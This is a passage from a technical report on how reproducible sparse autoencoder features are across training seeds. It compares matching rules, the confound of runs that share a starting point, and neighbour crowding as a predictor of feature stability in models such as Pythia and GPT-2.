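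Gaps made up 8% of the Korean words and 10% of the English ones. The proportion can be much higher between two SAEs. In the large Llama dictionary that Paulo and Belrose studied, about 70% of the features had no shared counterpart in the SAE trained with the other seed. A correction that only improves the choice of partner would still match most of those features to a wrong partner.

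## Training the same autoencoder twice

Researchers who train the same autoencoder twice don't have a list of correct matches, but their comparison is simpler than matching words across languages. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so nobody has to fit a map between two spaces, and any disagreement comes from training. Even so, the published shares of features that recur range from about 1% to more than 90%. Hubs seem to explain little of this range. The matching rule, the dictionary size, the amount of training and whether the two runs actually started from different directions matter much more. Numbers without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

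### A strict rule and a low share

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Their main test case was a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on 8 billion tokens of text. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active features on each input.

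They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7. In Pythia, 42% of the features met this standard. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a dictionary of 131,072 features.

The matched pairs fell into two groups, with an average cosine of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. The chance level for this dictionary is about 0.15, so even the pairs in the second group are closer than random directions would be. Those pairs may be weakly related features, or they may lie in a region where many features point in similar directions.

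A feature without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately when the feature would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters inside words. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell with each added seed, but the fitted curve levels off above zero, so more seeds would probably not find partners for all of them.

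Larger dictionaries and larger *k* lowered the shared fraction, and longer training raised it. Autoencoders trained with the older activity penalty shared more features between seeds than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% of features shared between seeds, but with smaller dictionaries and the older penalty.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

With only two runs, a feature either recurs or doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues turned this into a probability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, chose one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each of its features:

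$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(a_i,\, b^{(s)}_j\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

Here $a_i$ is a decoder direction of the anchor and $b^{(s)}_j$ is one from run *s*. The rule is many-to-one and ignores the encoder. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, so a typical other run contained matches for about three quarters of the anchor's features. This is well above the 42% from Pythia, partly because the rule is looser.

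Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They report 52% stable and 10% unstable features in one table, and 45% and 8% in another for what looks like the same setting. Relatively few features had rates in the middle of the range. The shares varied a lot elsewhere:

| Model and layer | Features | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
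| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 16,384 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | 16,384 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 32% | 47% |

More training reduced instability without removing it. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Stable features, those that recur across training runs, contribute more to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Losing the stable features still harmed both measures much more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

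All 96 runs saw the same activations in the same order, so the training procedure might have produced some of the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine thresholds. This is a good null baseline because it keeps the training and matching the same and removes only the structure that the language model learned. It doesn't control for crowding, since activations from random weights may be spread differently. Explanations of the random model's features could still score highly, so a plausible explanation would not have revealed that a feature was unstable.

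The researchers also varied the threshold for five types of autoencoder trained on GPT-2. This did not change the ranking of the types, but a stricter threshold always lowered the share of stable features and raised the share of unstable ones. A statement such as "52% of features are stable" therefore holds only for a cosine threshold of 0.7.

### The same subspace with different directions

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that an unstable feature is often one of several ways to describe something that every run finds, rather than noise. In sets of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 times the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 0.81 for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable features also captured nearly as much of the variance of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own main directions did.

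This is reasonable evidence that the runs share a region, but the region is large, since the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. If they were evenly spread in 768 dimensions, 450 random directions would capture 59% of their variance, so the result is stronger evidence when it holds for fewer directions. With 16,384 features in 450 dimensions, the best match expected by chance has a cosine similarity of only about 0.19, so features can share this whole region and still have no match near 0.7.

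Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features to show that the mechanism is possible. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the generic features almost perfectly in every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself better than chance.

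The toy model supports this explanation less clearly than it seems to. In a plane, two directions have a cosine above 0.7 whenever they are within about 46 degrees of each other. If each run had learned 20 random directions inside the plane, a feature would have a match above 0.7 in another run 99.7% of the time. A rate near 25% suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane or that few of them lay in it. Different choices of direction within a shared subspace can explain unstable features when the subspace is large, as it is in GPT-2, but in a plane there must be another cause as well. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises from such choices.

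### How many matches depend on sharing a partner

One-to-one matching stops several features from sharing a partner, so the number of matches it removes is an upper limit on the number due to hubs. Any feature with a partner above 0.7 under one-to-one matching also has one under many-to-one matching. Gerasimov and colleagues found a 97.8% overlap between the two sets of matched features, so the stricter rule removed only 2.2% of the matches. That is about 270 features if three quarters of the 16,384 features had matches. Some of these will have shared a partner for legitimate reasons, so hubs account for very few of the matches above 0.7 in this setting.

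This is reassuring about the stability labels in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the same many-to-one rule to assign them. The threshold excludes weaker matches, which are more susceptible to hubs, so the comparison provides much less evidence about them.

The average cosine can be nearly the same under max-cosine and one-to-one matching even when many features share partners. Paulo and Belrose found that the mean max cosine was only slightly higher than the mean after one-to-one matching, for dictionaries of different sizes and training lengths. But the difference is also small for random dictionaries, such as the earlier example of 512 features in 128 dimensions, where the mean fell from 0.266 to 0.255. Max-cosine matching leaves about 37% of the candidates in that example unused, so one-to-one matching has to give at least 37% of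 the features a new partner. The paper's feature-by-feature comparison is better evidence that few partners were shared, because the vast majority of features had the same cosine under both methods.

The 97.8% figure also may not hold for other layers or models. Layer 4 of GPT-2 had more than twice as many unstable features as layer 7, so more of its features lacked a strong match and could be matched to a hub instead. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the hub in the earlier shared-direction example was far stronger in 4,096 dimensions than in 768.

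Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, set up a comparison that could measure the gap directly. They studied how features change when a compression method called pruning sets some of a language model's weights to zero. They defined three match rates at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9:

- The one-way rate is the share of features in *A* whose best match in *B* reaches the threshold.
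- The mutual rate also requires the two features to be mutual nearest neighbours.
- The greedy rate pairs features one-to-one, starting with the highest cosine in the whole table and working down.

The mutual rate can never exceed the greedy rate, because nothing can take either member of a mutual pair before the greedy procedure reaches that pair. The greedy rate can never exceed the one-way rate. The toy dictionaries from the first section show how the gaps depend on the threshold:

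| Threshold | One-way | Greedy | Mutual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

At 0.7, the one-way and greedy rates differ because of the feature $a_1$, whose only good match was already taken. They agree at 0.5 because a poorer partner is good enough, and at 0.9 because $a_1$ fails under any rule. The gap at a single threshold can therefore miss a lot of sharing. The paper reports only the mutual rate at 0.7, so the size of the gap in real dictionaries is unknown. Reporting the one-way and greedy rates at each threshold would take almost no extra computation, since all three rates come from the same table of cosines.

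### Four features around one

Max-cosine matching can also give very different answers in the two directions. Suppose that *A* has four features, each with a cosine of 0.8 to the same feature $b_1$. *B* has three other features that point elsewhere and have a best cosine of only 0.1 to anything in *A*. Then

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B) = 0.80, \qquad \mathrm{MMCS}(B,A) = \frac{0.8 + 3\times 0.1}{4} \approx 0.28$$

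By the 0.7 rule, *B* contains all of *A*'s features, but *A* contains only a quarter of *B*'s. *A*'s four features need not be duplicates. If they differ from $b_1$ in unrelated ways, their cosines with each other are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the threshold. Averaging the two directions gives 0.54, which hides the difference between them.

When two runs of the same autoencoder differ only in their random seed, the expected matching score is the same in both directions. Cases where four features in one run share the same nearest feature in the other can occur equally often in each direction, so their effects cancel out when the two scores are compared. Similar scores therefore don't rule out shared partners. A large difference suggests that the dictionaries differ systematically, for example in size or training objective.

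When four features all match the same feature, that feature may be a hub, or the cause may be *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features in one dictionary replace a broad feature in another. The earlier example of Python, Java and C features that all match one code feature would be splitting, and the many-to-one match would then be correct.

The activity similarity $r_{ij}$ can distinguish a broad feature from a hub, but only with a modest threshold. If four narrow features divide the broad feature's activity equally and keep the same activation strengths, each has a similarity of 0.5 to it. A cutoff of 0.7 would reject all four correct matches, although 0.5 is far above the near-zero value expected between a hub and its unrelated partners.

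Matching by decoder cosine can also miss feature splitting. If the broad direction is the average of *m* perpendicular narrow directions, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{m}$. This is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three, so a two-way split passes the usual threshold but a three-way split does not.

Researchers have often taken splitting as a sign that dictionaries have no natural set of features, because a larger dictionary seems to replace the old features with finer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this replacement is temporary. They assume that the model's vectors are built from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They prove that, under further conditions, dictionaries of increasing size recover a growing list of the most common features. A broad feature that disappears when a dictionary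 grows should then return, alongside its narrower versions, when the dictionary grows further.

They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match at all five larger sizes. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered each level best. However, some broad features became harder to find at middle sizes and then easier again at larger ones.

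The theory is also consistent with the low overlap between seeds, since a large dictionary contains many rare features that it has not recovered reliably. But the theory depends on choosing the right sparsity, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from the activations inside a language model. Under this theory, the same broad feature can have several correct matches at one dictionary size and only one at another.

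### Why one score is 0.80 and another 30%

Song and colleagues think that consistency between runs is both measurable and achievable, and that researchers who develop, benchmark or share SAEs should report it as standard. Their score, the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* or PW-MCC, is the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one matching of two equally large dictionaries:

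$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{F}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

A practical argument for PW-MCC is that researchers who steer a model with a feature, or remove one to study its effect, assume that the feature is not an accident of one training run. PW-MCC can also help choose the sparsity, because it falls when *k* is too small or too large. Reconstruction can't identify the best value because it keeps improving as *k* grows.

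Two TopK autoencoders provably have identical dictionaries, up to order, length and sign, if they reconstruct the data perfectly, their encoders recover the activities exactly, and the data contain enough combinations of features. Real autoencoders don't reconstruct perfectly, and nobody can check whether real data contain enough combinations. The theorem shows that agreement is possible, so Song and colleagues treat a high score on a language model as empirical evidence only.

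They also compared PW-MCC with the recovery of known features in artificial data. With 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 on recovery and standard ones scored 0.63. But random directions would score about 0.6 here, because in only 8 dimensions a random direction often lies fairly close to one of the true ones. The standard autoencoders had therefore recovered almost nothing by the end of training, though a reader could mistake 0.63 for partial success.

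In another of their experiments, two dictionaries disagreed noticeably even though both were nearly right. Dictionaries of 160 features, trained on data with only 80 true ones, matched the true features at 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. A dictionary with more features than it needs can learn several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs keep different versions. Conjecture argued that agreement between dictionaries suggests that both are right, but this result shows that disagreement doesn't mean either is far wrong.

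On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable to the 30% for Llama, because PW-MCC is an average without a threshold. If 30% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.4, the PW-MCC would be 0.57. Its chance level is also above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every such score with random dictionaries, and rescaling 0.80 so that chance is 0 gives about 0.76.

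The difference between an average and a share explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues report that 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. With a mean of 0.80, this implies that between about half and 83% of the pairs exceeded 0.7, which is still well above 30%. Their dictionary was an eighth the size of the Llama one, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues also tried many settings and kept those with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 shows what is achievable rather than what is typical.

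The encoder condition in Paulo and Belrose's rule may make the largest difference. Two papers report a looser criterion beside it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts features whose best decoder match exceeds 0.7 in absolute value. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* counts features that get the same partner from the encoder and decoder matchings, whatever the cosines. The strict rule is the same in both:

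| Dictionary | Looser criterion | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 48% (decoder match) | 1.7% |
| Pythia-70M | under 10% (decoder match) | under 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens | 67% (same partner) | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens | 83% (same partner) | 29% |

From the first row alone, one could claim that half of the features are reproducible or that almost none are. We can't attribute the whole gap to one-to-one matching, because the strict rule also requires the encoder vectors to agree. The same-partner criterion has another weakness. Many autoencoders start with each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector. If they stayed copies, matching by encoder and matching by decoder would give every feature the same partner, even for two unrelated dictionaries.

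The similarity of matched features also varies widely around the average. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the mean cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. They then asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched features' explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. This supports using decoder cosine as a rough guide to meaning when both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations.

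Song and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders were more consistent than standard ones. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, fewer than 1% of the standard autoencoder's features were unstable, although its reconstruction was worse. Song and colleagues' standard autoencoders had many features that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency. The results may therefore conflict because the groups trained their autoencoders and treated rare features differently. Neither type has yet been shown to be more reproducible in general.

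### Runs that start from the same place

Agreement between seeds was much lower in Borobia and colleagues' pruning study than in any of the main results above. For autoencoders trained on the same model, the mutual rate at 0.7 was 1.1% to 3.9%. Short training is a likely reason, since they used only 1.5 million tokens. Requiring matches to be mutual is unlikely to be the main cause, because about half of the features in two random dictionaries form mutual pairs.

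Borobia and colleagues found a far higher match rate when they compared an intact model with a pruned one. In Gemma 3 1B, 84% of features matched after a method called Wanda removed 20% of the weights, even though the pruning had made the model much worse at predicting text. They take the contrast with the seed results as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But it would be strange for a damaged model to share 84% of its features with the original when two dictionaries for the original share about 3%.

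This could be because both autoencoders began with the same random directions, as the paper's use of seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons suggests. A shared start would also explain the study's most surprising result, that rare features match best after pruning. After 30% of Gemma 3's weights were removed by size, 76% of the rarest fifth of features still matched, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. A rare feature receives few training updates, so it stays close to where it began and should match well when two runs share a start. It should match badly when they don't, and Song and colleagues did find that rare features matched worse than frequent ones between separate seeds.

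*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* contains similar evidence. In two of its three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). If the dictionaries had started independently, a given pair would share a number less than once in 16,000 cases. The first pair has a very low average cosine, and its two explanations overlap only in mentioning mathematical expressions, so the two features probably share little more than a starting point. According to Paulo and Belrose, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection from Google DeepMind, also began from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between layers.

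*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested the effect of a shared start directly. Archetypal SAEs restrict each decoder direction to a mixture of data points, and their inventors presented them as more stable across runs. Their usual training also starts every run from the same cluster centres. The study gave that start to an ordinary TopK autoencoder without the restriction and measured the distance between matched features, where lower means more stable:

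| | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable on both models, so the restriction can't be causing the stability. Researchers may deliberately use a shared start to get two dictionaries with comparable numbering. But a high match rate then no longer shows that training reaches the same features from different starting points, which is what a seed comparison is supposed to test.

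Two directions may stay close to a common starting point without having the same effect on the model, so it can help to check what the matched features do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs reach a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. In DINOv2, the share that passed the effect test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Borobia and colleagues' results suggest that the two counts can differ. When they removed features that matched well between the intact and pruned models, the effect on the output differed by at most 1.2% from the effect of removing features that matched badly.

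## Crowded features: a direct test of the geometric explanation

A crowded feature, one with many similar neighbours, might match a neighbour of its true counterpart in another run, not the counterpart itself. Geometry could therefore produce some of the agreement between seeds even where hubs produce almost none. In November 2026, Lim, Dasari and colleagues tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Features in crowded regions matched more often, but the matched features also fired on the same tokens, which crowding alone doesn't explain.

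### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Lim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on a middle layer of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. Their main results come from three seeds with *k* = 64 and 1 billion tokens of training. They called a feature stable if its best matches in the other two runs both had a cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if neither match did. By this definition, 64% of the features were stable.

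They defined the crowding of a feature as its average cosine to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary:

$$\mathrm{crowding}(a_i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

In a dictionary of 8,192 random directions, every feature would have a crowding of about 0.15.

Crowding was one of six statistics they computed from a single run to try to predict stability without running more seeds. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

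| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean activity when active | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Length of encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| How often the feature fires | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.865 |

All six together reached 0.869. These figures exclude features that matched in only one of the other runs and features that fired fewer than 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens. Leaving out the borderline cases makes stability look easier to predict than it would be across a whole dictionary.

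Crowding is the best single predictor, but the other five statistics still reach 0.837 without it. A feature's contribution to reconstruction predicts almost as well on its own. Much of crowding's predictive power may therefore come from the tendency of strong features to recur. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small and two other models when they compared seeds by activity instead of decoder direction. They ranked features by energy (mean squared activity). The strongest features, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%.

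The result also holds in other models, though less strongly. A classifier that Lim and colleagues fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M and 0.772 on GPT-2 small. They first had to rescale the statistics for GPT-2, because reconstruction contributions vary 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. Without the rescaling, the classifier scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Crowding was again the best single predictor in GPT-2, but it scored only 0.698.

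A feature can be fairly crowded without belonging to a distinct cluster. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applied HDBSCAN, a method that groups points in dense regions and treats the rest as noise, to SAE features. The method placed at most about 35% of features in clusters in any layer of GPT-2 small, and fewer than 10% in Gemma 2 2B. Since 57% of the GPT-2 features in the crowding study were stable, many stable features probably lie outside any cluster.

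### Why the result was a surprise

Lim and colleagues expected isolated features to recur across runs more often than crowded ones, because if only one direction can represent something, every run has to learn it. In a crowded region, many slightly different sets of directions might reconstruct the activations equally well, so each run could end up with a different set.

The result is compatible with the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, that unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones. Fewer dimensions should bring neighbours closer, but the effect is small. Confining the same number of random directions to 450 dimensions instead of 620, roughly the two effective ranks in that study, raises their crowding by only about 0.02. The unstable features can therefore lie in fewer dimensions and still have no close neighbours.

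One explanation Lim and colleagues offer is that crowded regions represent important concepts, which every run needs many features to describe, while isolated features are accidents of the random start. The part about isolated features could be true simply because random starting directions are isolated and differ between seeds, so any feature that training has barely moved will be both isolated and unstable. Earlier in training, at 50 million tokens, only 15% of the labelled features were stable, and the six statistics predicted stability even better than at the end (0.937).

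Firing frequency does not predict stability well (0.610), although on this account it also should, because a feature that rarely fires receives few updates. A more direct test would measure the cosine between each feature and its starting direction to see whether isolated features have moved less.

### What a random rotation can rule out

The other explanation is that the matches are partly false. Crowding and stability are both computed from decoder cosines, so dense packing might raise both without any real correspondence between features. Lim and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the partner dictionary. The rotation preserves the cosines within that dictionary, so it stays just as crowded, but its features no longer point in the same directions as their counterparts.

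After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7, so there were no stable features left to predict. The researchers instead labelled the best-scoring features as stable, in the same proportion as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels at 0.501, almost exactly chance. They concluded that crowding's predictive power in the real data reflects genuine correspondence between seeds and not density.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test was almost certain to come out this way. A random rotation makes each partner direction equally likely to land anywhere on the sphere, however crowded its dictionary is. The expected number of pairs above 0.7 is therefore practically zero, as it is for two completely random dictionaries. The same symmetry explains the AUROC, since crowded and isolated features have identical distributions of best-match scores against a randomly rotated partner, and crowding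 can therefore predict the labels only by luck.

The rotation rules out that density in one dictionary raises its scores against an unrelated one, but not the more serious possibility that both dictionaries are dense in the same places because they describe the same activations. A random rotation destroys the individual matches along with any mean direction, low-dimensional region or cluster that the two runs share, so it is a much easier baseline to beat than one that keeps these shared structures.

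A shared low-dimensional region probably wouldn't be enough to produce matches at 0.7. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the variance of TopK decoder directions falls across successive principal axes as a power law, with exponents from −0.54 to −0.72. If the 512-dimensional dictionaries here followed the same power laws, their effective dimension would be between about 110 and 250, which would raise the chance floor from 0.17 to between 0.24 and 0.35.

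Shared clusters could raise match scores much more. Suppose each run has a cluster of 100 features around the same centre, and each feature has a weight of 0.85 on the central direction and is otherwise random. The cosine between two features from different runs is about 0.85² = 0.72, and the best of 100 candidates scores about 0.75. All 100 features would count as stable although none has a true counterpart. They would also be very crowded, with an average cosine of about 0.74 to their ten nearest neighbours. Crowding would therefore predict stability for purely geometric reasons, and a random rotation would not reveal this because it would move the two clusters apart.

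Lim and colleagues report that near-duplicate features are rare, which is some evidence against clusters this tight. But such counts depend on the cutoff, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) warns. In the example, most pairs would count as duplicates at a cutoff of 0.7 and none at 0.8. A better baseline would rotate each cluster about its own centre instead of rotating the whole dictionary. This would keep the dense regions in place and remove only the match between individual features.

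### Matched features fire on the same tokens

Comparing features' activity is a better test than the rotation. Lim and colleagues correlated each stable feature's activity over the test tokens with that of its best match in another seed. The median correlation was 0.90 for both *k* = 64 and *k* = 128. The median was no higher than 0.03 when they instead used the second-best match, the feature's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, or a random feature that fires about as often.

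In the cluster example, the best match's cosine would be only about 0.004 higher than the second-best's, and there would be no reason for only one of them to fire with the feature. The real matches behave very differently, so most of them can't be arbitrary members of a shared cluster.

Second-best matches may have low correlations because features that point in similar directions divide the inputs between them. A sparse autoencoder gains little from activating two nearly identical features at once. This would also explain the low correlation between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. But if each run divided the inputs differently, a feature's best match would often fire on only some of the right tokens. The median correlation of 0.90 for best matches suggests that different runs usually divide the inputs in the same way.

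Agreement was also highest among the most crowded features, where false matches should be most common because the second-best candidates are closest. The correlation was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. This is the strongest evidence against the geometric explanation. A separate correlation for the second-best matches in the most crowded tenth would make it stronger, since the 0.03 limit describes stable features as a whole.

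The correlations that Patil and colleagues reported were each the highest among many candidates. The 0.90 was not directly selected for being high, because the researchers chose each partner by decoder cosine and only then looked at activity. Suvorikova and colleagues had proved that decoder cosine and shared activity can differ completely, so the two measures did not have to agree. Their agreement is still not entirely independent evidence, because each encoder began as a copy of its decoder and some of that similarity may survive training.

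Finally, Lim and colleagues tightened the definition of stability, requiring a feature to have a correlation of at least 0.5 with its match in both other seeds. The six-statistic classifier scored 0.872, almost the same as before. False matches therefore can't explain why stability is predictable, although this score doesn't show how much crowding contributes.

All of these checks start from features that have already passed the 0.7 threshold, so they can detect false matches but not missed ones. An isolated feature might have a partner that fires on the same tokens but has a decoder cosine of only 0.6 with it, and the study would count the feature as unstable. If isolated features are more likely to be missed this way, crowding partly predicts how closely a feature's directions align between two runs, not only whether both runs have the feature. Correlating the unstable features' activity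 with their best matches' activity would show how often this happens.

### When almost nothing matches

With *k* = 256, only 3.4% of features were stable, and 69% were dead, meaning they never fired. Even among the features that did fire, only about 16% were stable, so dead features explain only part of the difference from the smaller values of *k*.

The threshold could also have been wrong for the *k* = 256 dictionary, because its decoder directions are less similar to one another. Its best-match cosines overlapped with a null baseline, while those for *k* = 64 and 128 were clearly separate from theirs. Lim and colleagues therefore set a new threshold for each *k*. They computed the highest cosine between a feature and several random others, repeated this to get a null distribution, and used its 95th percentile as the threshold. The match rate for *k* = 256 rose from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%.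 For *k* = 64 and 128, it was 65.7–83.5%.

The new threshold is probably too lenient. By design, 5% of unrelated features pass it, which could account for a third or more of the matches at *k* = 256. The null also takes the best of several candidates, while the real score takes the best of all 8,192. Searching fewer candidates produces lower null scores, which lowers the threshold. Agreement stays low even though both effects inflate it, so the low stability at *k* = 256 is real and not a product of the 0.7 rule.

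Gerasimov and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trend in GPT-2. As *k* rose from 32 to 80, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%, while reconstruction improved. A likely reason is that an autoencoder with more active features can reconstruct the same activations in more ways. With 256 active features in 512 dimensions, training may do little to favor any particular set. The six statistics also predict stability less well at *k* = 256 (0.708), so the findings about crowding mainly apply to dictionaries that are already fairly reproducible.

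### Same data, same order, no interventions

Every run processed the same activations in the same order, so the seeds differed only in their starting directions. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match and may help explain the high average best-match cosines between seeds, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 across the four models. Nobody has checked whether crowded features still recur more when the data order varies between runs.

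The training text strongly influences which features appear. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared autoencoders trained on embeddings of machine-learning papers with ones trained on embeddings of astronomy papers. The vast majority of features had no good match, and the mismatch grew with *k* and dictionary size. Even the astronomy dictionary's family of machine-learning features had an average cosine of only 0.59 to its best matches. Switching fields is, however, a far bigger change than reordering one data set.

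The study also includes no causal tests. Two features that fire together may still affect the model's output differently. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, the formula from Suvorikova and colleagues implies that the effects can be at most as similar as the activity. A value of 0.90 therefore allows similar effects but doesn't guarantee them.

Bal tested how well geometry predicts effects in a toy model by removing each matched feature and measuring the ratio of the change in its target to the change in everything else. Among matches that fired, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of this ratio in a well-trained autoencoder, but only 0.47 in a poor one. Decoder similarity may therefore predict effects fairly well in a good dictionary but only weakly in one like the *k* = 256 case.

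### A problem for CSLS as a measure of match strength

These results suggest that CSLS, the hub correction that subtracts each member's average cosine to its nearest neighbours in the other set, could lower the scores of the SAE features that recur most reliably. No experiment has tested this on SAEs. Conneau and colleagues explain that the correction raises the scores of isolated vectors and lowers those of vectors in dense areas. In word translation the dense areas contain the hubs, but in the Pythia dictionaries they contain the most reliably recurring features.

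CSLS subtracts a quantity that is almost the same as crowding. Both are averages of a feature's cosines to nearby features, and both studies used ten neighbours. The neighbours come from the feature's own dictionary for crowding and from the other dictionary for CSLS. When two runs have similar dictionaries, the main difference is that the CSLS average also includes the match itself.

Here are three invented pairs. The two members of each pair have equally crowded surroundings:

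| Pair | Match cosine | Average of the nine other neighbours | Average of all ten | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.535 | 0.63 |
| Isolated | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.220 | 1.26 |
| Isolated, weaker match | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.81 |

The first two pairs match equally well, but the crowded pair gets half the other's score. It also scores below the third pair, whose cosine of 0.60 would fail the usual threshold. If crowded features are the ones that recur, ranking matches by CSLS, or averaging CSLS over a dictionary, would underrate many of the most reproducible features.

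CSLS may still be useful for choosing a partner. Suppose the crowded feature's main rival candidate has a cosine of 0.55 and lies in the same dense region, so that its neighbourhood average is also about 0.535. The rival's CSLS is then about 0.03, far below 0.63. Candidates in the same region have nearly equal penalties, which cancel when those candidates are compared with each other but not when pairs from different regions are compared.

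The two uses are easy to separate. SAE researchers could select partners by CSLS, as Conneau and colleagues did with words. They could then report each pair's plain cosine against a suitable null, along with the correlation between the two features' activity.

It is still unclear whether SAE matching needs a hub correction. No published study seems to have measured the skewness of k-occurrence between SAE dictionaries or matched their features by CSLS. Borobia and colleagues used mutual matching, which limits hubs but does not measure them. Nielsen and colleagues measured skewness only for tokens and passages, and Bal reported counts only for the features that several probes shared.

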